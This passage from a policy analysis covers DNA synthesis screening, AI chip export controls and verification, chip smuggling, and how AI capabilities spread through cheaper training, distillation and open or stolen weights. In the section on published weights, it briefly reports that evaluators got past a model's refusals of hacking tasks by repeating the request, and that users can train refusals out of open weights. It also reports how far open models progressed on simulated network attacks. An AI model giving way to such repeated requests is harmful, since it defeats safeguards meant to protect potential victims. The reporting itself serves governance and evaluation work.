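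The remaining 3% matters because a design tool can produce many variants. But an attacker would not know which ones worked, and repeated orders could attract attention. A more basic weakness is that the software compares orders with proteins already known to be harmful. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, said that predicting the danger of entirely new proteins is still a significant challenge.

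Still, unlike the virologists in the H5N1 dispute, the researchers could get the flaw fixed before publishing it, because a few software makers could update their programs.

### American, British and European rules

Screening was largely voluntary at first, and the United States still has no general legal requirement to screen. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, which the industry turned into its own standards, and revised the guidance in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal life-science funding. Recipients were to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed a new federal framework.

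From October 2026 the framework would also have covered sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they did not come from a regulated organism (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security). But in May 2025 President Trump signed an order on biological research that required agencies to revise or replace the framework. In September 2026 ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, was still promising on its website to provide an update once a new version was ready (ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

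Even in full force, the framework would have left out buyers without federal funding, a gap like the one in the 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urged Congress to extend the requirement to these buyers in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). In June 2026, an open letter from scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping (GEN's *Open Letter* (2026)).

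The British government published guidance in October 2024 that recommends similar checks but does not require them. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory across the European Union as part of a Biotech Act. The proposal would become binding only if the European Parliament and the member governments adopt it.

A company that screens orders carefully pays for the checks and may lose impatient customers to one that does not. This is the best argument for a law, and also the reason one country's law would not be enough. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* replies that Chinese companies would have to meet an American standard to sell in the United States. That seems plausible for their American orders, but it gives them less reason to screen orders from anywhere else.

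### The limits of the chokepoint

DNA synthesis is a much weaker chokepoint than fissile material, because many dangerous organisms exist in nature or in laboratory freezers. Aum Shinrikyo's programme did not depend on ordering DNA. Screening is most useful against someone who wants a pathogen that is otherwise very hard to get, such as smallpox, or one that does not exist yet. A single screening mistake is also more serious than a single mistake in controlling fissile material, because a laboratory can copy the DNA it receives.

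Benchtop synthesis machines could weaken the chokepoint further, since their owners can make DNA without ordering it from a provider. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that James Diggans, who co-wrote the *Science* study, suggests manufacturers should screen buyers. That would stop some suspicious buyers, but it wouldn't show manufacturers what the machines are later used to make. The 2024 framework therefore also asked manufacturers to build sequence screening into the machines and keep its database up to date. Bostrom's proposal to leave synthesis to a few providers would avoid the problem, but it would slow work at every laboratory that now finds the machines useful.

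## Computing power as the controllable input for AI

DNA synthesis is a weak chokepoint partly because a laboratory can copy whatever DNA it receives, which nobody can do with a chip. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and very few companies can make them, so compute is the part of AI most like fissile material. The United States has tried since 2022 to keep such chips from China. China has far less compute than American companies, but by one estimate almost half of what it has comes from smuggled and rented chips.

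### The case for controlling compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., February 2024) argues that compute is easier to control than the other inputs to AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. Evidence from 2026 supports some of these claims better than others.

Large training runs are detectable because they need so much equipment and electricity in one place. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips from the American company Nvidia draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 20,000 American homes. Cottier and Bye (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, show how much outsiders can learn from such signs in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study of a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips.

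The campus has rows of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so Cottier and Bye used satellite photographs to identify and count the cooling units. They left out one zone that had too few for modern AI servers. Four buildings elsewhere had enough to cool computers drawing 286 megawatts. Vapour over a cooling tower and the blurred colours of moving fans indicated that some of the buildings were running.

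Converting power into a number of chips was less certain. Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales to conclude that three working buildings held about 113,000 of its Ascend chips, equal in performance to 81,000 H100s. Their 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, a factor of nearly four. Compute is easy to quantify for someone who can count the chips on site, but outside estimates are much rougher. Photographs also do not show whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

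Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, if necessary by unplugging it. An exporting government therefore gives up much of this power when the chip leaves the country. Most AI developers also rent chips over the internet, so banning chip sales to a company does not by itself stop that company from using them.

The AI chip supply chain is still very concentrated. Sastry and colleagues estimate that Nvidia designs more than 90% of data-centre AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced ones. It relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Developing these machines took decades and billions of dollars, so a rival cannot quickly produce a replacement.

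Huawei is the main exception. Epoch AI estimates that it had sold about 1.5 million units of its two main Ascend chips by the end of March 2026. But Huawei has also relied on TSMC. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's chips and found a processor that TSMC had made.

### Chips and uranium

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium, because both are long, expensive processes that turn an ordinary input into something a government may want to control. In this analogy, chips correspond to centrifuges, a data centre to an enrichment plant, the data the chips process to uranium, and the trained model to the enriched product.

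The comparison favours AI controls on the number of suppliers. Each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company. If the Dutch government stops ASML from selling to a country, that country cannot turn to a less scrupulous supplier, as the Khan network's customers could.

The IAEA tracks quantities of uranium and plutonium, and the number of centrifuges matters mainly for estimating how fast a state could enrich uranium. The equivalent material in AI is data, which can't be tracked in the same way because anyone can copy it. Controls on chips are therefore less like the IAEA's accounting of nuclear material than like export controls on centrifuges, which Iraq and A. Q. Khan evaded.

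Chips are much harder to make than the 1960s centrifuges that Kemp thinks nearly every state can now build. To match the leading AI developers, a country must either keep up with chips that improve every year or two or use more of its older chips, which takes more electricity and more factories. Highly enriched uranium stays usable for far longer than any government will last, but chips become obsolete, so a country that loses its supply of new ones falls further behind each year, even if it keeps all its old ones.

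Kemp's argument is stronger against attempts to keep a fixed level of AI capability out of reach. The compute needed to reach a given level falls as algorithms improve, so chips that are inadequate this year may be sufficient later.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their comparison with uranium. Chips emit no radiation, so a detector at a port cannot find them in a container, and inspectors have no measurement comparable to those that show what is in a drum of uranium. Enriched uranium also has fewer uses than a capable AI model, so its owner's purpose is easier to guess.

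Released weights are the most serious limit on governing AI through computing power, because nuclear technology has no equivalent. Someone with a bomb design still needs fissile material, but downloaded weights can be copied, sent to others and used without the chips that trained them. Controlling chips can affect who trains a model and when, but it has much less effect on who uses the model once its weights are released.

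### A training threshold and a significant quantity

Some laws apply special rules to a model if its training used more than a set amount of compute. The number of chips this takes follows from a simple formula:

training compute = number of chips × useful speed of each chip × time

An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. In a large training run it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so a reasonable estimate of its useful speed is 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At that speed, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 29,000 chips, which would draw about 37 megawatts, not counting cooling.

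A developer with fewer chips can complete the same run by taking longer. The run would take 50 days on 58,000 chips or nearly three years on 2,900. It would take about 36 days on the working chips at Horinger if all of them were available. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much compute as those chips and could finish in under three days.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above its main threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same figure in a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September. The California law requires large developers above the threshold to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul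 signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26.

The European Union's AI Act uses a lower figure, 10^25 FLOP, or about 2,900 H100s running for 100 days. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this poses "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and protect the model from theft. The developer can also argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

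Like the IAEA's significant quantity, these thresholds are round figures that officials use to decide where to concentrate, and small amounts fall below them. Sastry and colleagues also recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy.

The significant quantity has a much firmer basis than a compute threshold. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, and the amount does not change from year to year. The number of FLOP needed to make a model dangerous is unknown and depends on the data and the algorithm. A small model trained on biological data could be more useful for making a weapon than a much larger model trained on ordinary text. Biden's order therefore set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold.

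The two measures also require different records. Eight kilograms of plutonium can go into only one bomb, but 29,000 chips that have finished one training run can start another the next day. An inspector would have to know how long the chips ran and what they were used for, as well as how many there were. Developers currently calculate the totals themselves, and no inspector checks their figures against the chips the way the IAEA checks a plant's accounts against its plutonium.

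A threshold can still be useful without marking the exact point of danger. The European and Californian rules use thresholds to determine which developers must test their models and explain their precautions. Compute is one of the few things a developer can estimate before training begins, and so before most tests of a model's capabilities. But the thresholds need regular revision. In 2023, a training run of 10^26 FLOP was larger than any publicly known, and the largest data centre could now complete one in less than three days.

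### Ways to verify chips

If governments agreed to limit AI training runs, each would want evidence that the others were complying. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker examines the nuclear record and concludes that verifying limits on large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear agreements has been, if governments prepare. They would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete inspection system that they could expand quickly once there was political will.

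Some of the methods are already in use, while others are only proposals:

| Method | What it could show | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who is supposed to have each chip | Makers have sales records, but there is no international registry |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Nvidia has developed optional software |
| Site inspection | Whether the chips are present and working | Nvidia and the US Commerce Department check some buyers |
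| Satellite and power evidence | How large a data centre is and whether it is running | Independent analysts do this now |
| Monitoring of the computation | Whether a training run broke a limit | Mostly research |

A registry would record each chip's serial number when it leaves the factory and each later sale, much like the IAEA's accounts for fuel assemblies. Like those accounts, it would be only as reliable as the checks that the chips are where their owners say they are.

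A location check could provide some of that assurance without a visit. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 km away. If the computer is in Singapore, a reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look nearer without extracting the key.

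The owner can also disconnect the chip. A chip that stops responding is like a broken seal on a drum of plutonium, a reason to send an inspector but not proof of theft. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that American policymakers increasingly see location checks as a good way to detect smuggling. The article introduces a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on what such checks can and cannot do.

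Inspectors can also be deceived. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes March 2026 charges against three men, including a co-founder of an American server manufacturer. A company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of the manufacturer's servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sent many of them on to China in unmarked boxes and filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to show the manufacturer's auditors. Some of the replicas were used again for a later Commerce Department inspection, and a security camera recorded two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them. The allegations have not yet been proven in court.

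A better inspection would probably have exposed the replicas. Inspectors can tell whether a server works by running a calculation on it, and a serial number stored inside the chip is harder to transfer than a sticker. The IAEA's sampling formula suggests that testing need not take long. If 1,000 of 10,000 declared servers were fakes, testing 23 chosen at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one. The owner could still ship real servers away after the inspection, so inspectors would need location checks or return visits to keep track of them.

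Chip orders can also be checked against the electricity available to run them. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that the servers in this case would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. The company that reportedly bought them was in Bangkok, and all of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of such capacity. Comparing the two figures could have prompted questions about where the servers would be used. Iraq's unexplained imports of growth medium were a similar clue.

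Checking what the chips are doing is the hardest part. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips save occasional fingerprints of the model's weights during training. The developer would also keep a record of the run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of it to check whether the fingerprints match. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and four colleagues identified six largely independent approaches to verification, including security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. They expected most of the technical approaches to need substantial further research.

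Companies and governments would also worry that inspectors might steal their algorithms or learn about military work. Sastry and colleagues thought that international monitoring of what chips compute would be unacceptably intrusive with the techniques available in 2024. In 2001, the United States raised a similar objection to inspections of drug companies. AI developers may eventually have a better way to address this concern, because software can sometimes prove a fact about a calculation without revealing the rest, but no government has yet accepted such a system for its most advanced work.

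### American rules since 2022

The only large practical test of controlling compute is the American effort to restrict China's supply. Brookings describes the first measures as cascading, because they covered the chips, the equipment for making chips and the components for making that equipment. Since then the rules have changed direction several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
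| October 2023 | Extension to chips that had stayed just within the first limits |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights |
| May 2025 | New administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies, and formal repeal of most of the Diffusion Rule |

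The H200 is more capable than the H100, so allowing its sale considerably relaxed export controls. The effect has been small so far. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new licences.

Rental was a much larger gap. A Chinese company could legally rent restricted chips in Malaysia or Singapore as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that an American agency was studying the practice after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, drew attention to it.

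The rule that followed took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

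"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At the useful speed assumed earlier, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so the limit is far too low for a large training run at a single site. Officials also count the compute of linked data centres together, which makes it harder to divide one run among several sites.

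The rule has already affected trade. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) cite a Korean press report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. They add that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Moving China's rented chips to American soil would be an odd result of the controls, although American officials could inspect the chips there and switch them off.

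### Smuggled and rented chips

Estimates of chip smuggling vary, but all recent ones are large. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total smuggled to China by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, with 90% confidence. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the low end would be right only if almost no smuggling had escaped notice. Tavenner quotes another estimate, that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

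Trade statistics provide separate evidence of chip smuggling. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such figures rarely match exactly, because countries classify goods differently, and some of the servers may have contained no restricted chips. Nanos and colleagues argue that many did, because the average server in some of the data they examine cost $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary one. They estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power.

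Restricted chips reach China by several routes. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found from Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had probably acquired them directly. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers detected traces of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models.

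The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, shows how far chip accounting is from nuclear accounting. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Chinese companies. Grunewald reports that when Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling, but no independent inspectorate exists to verify Nvidia's count. If the 50,000 chips were each as fast as an H100, they could perform a 10^26 FLOP run in about two months.

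Besides the $2.5 billion server case, US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with trying to send chips to China through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026). The US Department of Justice announced another arrest in October (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over twelve months for smuggling chip technology to China. More than half came from Applied Materials, which had shipped chipmaking equipment through a Korean subsidiary.

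These cases may deter other smugglers, but they come late and do not recover the chips. In the largest one, prosecutors allege that servers worth $510 million went to China in about three weeks in April and May 2025. The charges became public ten months later, long enough for three 100-day training runs. Chip enforcement has no equivalent of the IAEA's one-month detection goal.

Smuggling on this scale means the controls have not made chips excludable in the strict sense. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips is more than 20 times the number needed for a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days. If a nuclear control system lost track of enough plutonium for 20 bombs, it would be a disaster. The effect of losing track of chips is less clear, because a country competing to build the best model needs enough compute relative to its rivals, not just enough to pass a fixed threshold.

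### Huawei's chips and the size of the delay

By that relative standard, the controls look more successful. Cottier and Bye found that Horinger, probably one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, and they expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. China has enough land and electricity for such sites. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag in chip performance and efficiency to the American controls.

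Huawei also makes fewer chips than Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, combine the two shortfalls and project that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total compute. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but think it is unlikely to catch up, because the controls restrict the equipment it needs to make better chips in larger numbers. Smuggled chips can supplement Huawei's output, but smuggled chipmaking machines are much harder to hide and maintain. The limits on equipment may therefore matter more than the limits on chips.

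Chinese developers are nevertheless adapting their models to domestic chips. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, has released models that can run on Huawei's Ascend chips. This is evidence about running models, and training is usually harder to move to slower chips. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, whereas separate groups of chips can run a model for different customers. But using Huawei chips to serve customers frees Nvidia chips for training.

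Critics object that the controls have encouraged China to build an industry that the United States cannot influence. Sastry and colleagues list this among the risks of their own proposals. If Huawei eventually makes competitive chips in large numbers, the supply chain will no longer have a chokepoint in countries willing to cooperate with the United States. Defenders can reply that China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips well before 2022 and that selling it better equipment would have helped it do so. Both arguments are plausible, and they support different policies for chips and for the machines that make them, because selling chips to China might reduce demand for Huawei's, while selling the machines would help Huawei make more.

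American policy has followed neither argument consistently. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and predicts a policy somewhere in between. The record since 2022 supports that forecast. A smuggler or a Chinese developer can reasonably hope that next year's rules will be looser, which gives them more reason to wait and less reason to comply.

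Export controls have slowed China but have not kept it from training advanced models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months and attributes the pressure on Chinese developers to export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation. Nobody can observe how far behind China would have been without the controls, so it is uncertain how much of the delay they caused.

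A nine-month delay could matter a great deal to a government that wants its armed forces or companies to stay ahead. But if a government is worried that a model will help people make biological weapons or attack computer networks, the delay helps only if somebody uses it to prepare, for instance by screening DNA orders or repairing vulnerable software.

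## How AI capabilities spread after the first developer has them

The first developer to train a model with a new and dangerous capability is usually the only one to have it for a while. Others can catch up by training a similar model more cheaply, or by training on the first model's answers. People can also get the capability without training anything, if somebody publishes or steals a capable model's weights. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are roughly three to eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure.

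### Cheaper training

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper every year, because engineers find algorithms that need less compute and chip-makers sell more compute per dollar. For example, training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

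Their model combines both kinds of progress:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends, f_h converts it into FLOP at current chip prices, and f_a converts the FLOP into performance, p. Both functions rise over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more organisations can afford it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys more performance, so the largest developers move ahead while others catch up with those developers' older models. Tucker and colleagues (2020) had already described the same two effects for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*.

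Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and a large company trains its models with 10^26 FLOP while a small one uses 10^24. After about 4.2 years, the small company can match the large company's original model without using more compute. But by then the large company can do with 10^26 FLOP what would have taken 10^28 at the start, so its lead is as big as before. In practice the lead may grow, because large developers have also increased their spending. Pilz and colleagues report that OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4.

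The first developer's lead shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company with more compute now gains almost no advantage on that task.

Threefold is a round number. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halves every 8.4 months, or falls about 2.7-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 13 months. The waiting time is log(reduction) ÷ log(yearly fall), which gives:

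| Compute needed halves every | Yearly fall | From 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months | 1.9-fold | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
| 8.4 months (central estimate) | 2.7-fold | 2.3 years | 4.7 years |
| 7.6 months (the round number) | 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 5.3 months | 4.8-fold | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |

The new American limit on renting chips to Chinese companies is roughly 760 H100s, which can perform 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. At the central estimate, a customer within that limit could reproduce a model trained with 10^26 FLOP about 3.7 years after it appeared. The limit would have to keep falling to give the same protection.

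The cost of a given capability falls faster than the compute it requires, because chips also improve. Pilz and colleagues estimate that AI chips' performance per dollar doubles about every two years. Combined with the central estimate for compute, this means the cost falls by a factor of about 3.8 each year. Kembery also cites a similar projection from the think tank CNAS, of a thousandfold fall in five years.

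Some recent models suggest a much faster fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, scores 147.4 on an index that combines many tests, and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148.2. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5, an 86-fold difference in less than seven months. One pair of models is weak evidence, especially as Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative. xAI may also have used its compute inefficiently, and Moonshot could learn from other companies' models, whose training compute is not counted in the Kimi figure.

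Developers can slow the spread of algorithms by keeping them secret. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023. Its competitors then had to rely on leaks, their own discoveries and staff who changed employers. This is a commercial version of the secrecy Szilard asked of physicists studying fission in 1939, and it has the same weakness, because other competent researchers can find the ideas themselves.

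The largest developers will not always be the first to reach a dangerous capability, because specialised biological models can need far less compute. Pilz and colleagues point out that an early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took.

### Distillation

A developer can avoid some of the cost of training by distilling another model. It sends that model many questions, collects the answers (preferably with the reasoning written out), and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The new model can learn from worked solutions instead of finding them by trial and error, which takes far more compute.

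Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can raise a model's scores without making it bigger. In a table from Epoch AI, Qwen2.5 32B, a model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a version trained on answers from R1, its own much larger model, and this version scored 62%. By May a distilled model a quarter of the size was scoring 61%. Kembery gives an earlier example, Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained partly on textbook-style exercises generated by GPT-3.5 and matched or beat models about twice their size.

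DeepSeek distilled its own model, but a company that wants to distil a competitor's closed model has to buy access as a customer. The competitor can look for suspicious accounts and close them, and it can show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. These checks have much the same weakness as DNA order screening, because a buyer can spread its questions over many accounts and most heavy users are innocent. Ahmed's report on Chinese developers listed a crackdown on distillation among the pressures they face, so the checks may still have some effect.

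Distillation is better for catching up than for getting ahead, because it requires a model that already has the capability. A distilled model may also be worse than its test scores suggest. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests.

### Published and stolen weights

Publishing a model's weights spreads a capability fastest, because nobody else has to train a model. It also has benefits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. Researchers can study an open model directly, and a hospital or bank can use one without sending its data to anyone else.

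A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of the model. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), points out that publication ends these options permanently. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing it, but users who have the weights can often train the refusals out again. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of UK AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals just by asking again a few times.

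Nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published, and the same is true of a pathogen's genome. When scientists published the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, Bill Joy and the inventor Ray Kurzweil called the genome a recipe for destruction in the *New York Times*. But a reader of that genome still has to obtain the DNA, turn it into a live virus and grow it, which takes materials, equipment and tacit knowledge. Someone who downloads a model's weights needs only computers to run the model, and can rent them by the hour.

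How much this difference matters depends on the harm. A model that is good at hacking can carry out an attack itself once somebody connects it to the internet. A model that is good at virology can give advice or order supplies, but a person or an automated laboratory must do the physical work. Published weights are like a published genome in this respect, although the model can also help people with the work by answering their questions. Weights can also become more dangerous after publication, as users give the model better tools or train it further.

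A thief who copies closed weights can use them as freely as someone who downloads open ones. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Theft of weights would be harder to notice than theft of plutonium, because the owner would still have the original, so an inventory would find nothing missing.

The size of a model's weight file gives its owner some protection against theft. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a closed model of that size would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard disk. A thief could send it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about six hours. If the owner capped the data that could leave its servers at 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft would take 280 days, giving security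 staff much longer to notice it.

A cap does not prevent leaks by people who are allowed to have the file. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. The result depends heavily on the tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averages the lag of the leading open models on Epoch AI's own index. Mozilla compares the length of the tasks that models can complete.

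Other measurements are narrower or use tests that developers cannot see. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 on nine sets of problems, including two that developers could not have trained on.

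| Tests | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leader | 93 days |
| Artificial Analysis index, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the American leader | 177 days |
| Epoch AI index, January to May 2026 | Average of the leaders | 4 months |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | Open models in general | 4.4 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, the leader | 6–7 months |
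| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | Open models in general | About 7 months |
| Nine sets of problems in five fields, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |

The longer estimates of the lag are probably more accurate for practical purposes. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. A likely reason is that developers of open models train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests.

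Estimates of how far open models are behind closed ones can differ even when they use the same index. Edwards and Emberson found that open models were behind by an average of four months, or 8 points. But the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace an 8-point gain takes nearly seven months. The two figures may differ because closed models improve in jumps.

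The lag has grown on one measure and shrunk on another. On Epoch AI's index, it grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In hacking, UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. Barry's later figure of 6 to 7 months comes from different tests, so it does not show that the lag has grown again.

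A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat the top American models at building web pages and apps. But Kimi K3 was far behind in hacking tests. CAISI (2026) and UK AISI tested it on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none.

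However, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for the two most reliable closed models. An attacker who can run a model repeatedly may need only one success. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies mainly to small, badly protected organisations, of which there are many.

All these lags start at the closed model's public release. Raschka notes that a developer may have had the model, or a better one, for months before that. The lag behind the leading companies' private capabilities is therefore longer, but outsiders cannot measure by how much.

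### Cheap running and home computers

Once the weights are available, the main remaining cost is running the model, which has fallen even faster than the cost of training. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated the fall at 13-fold in a year.

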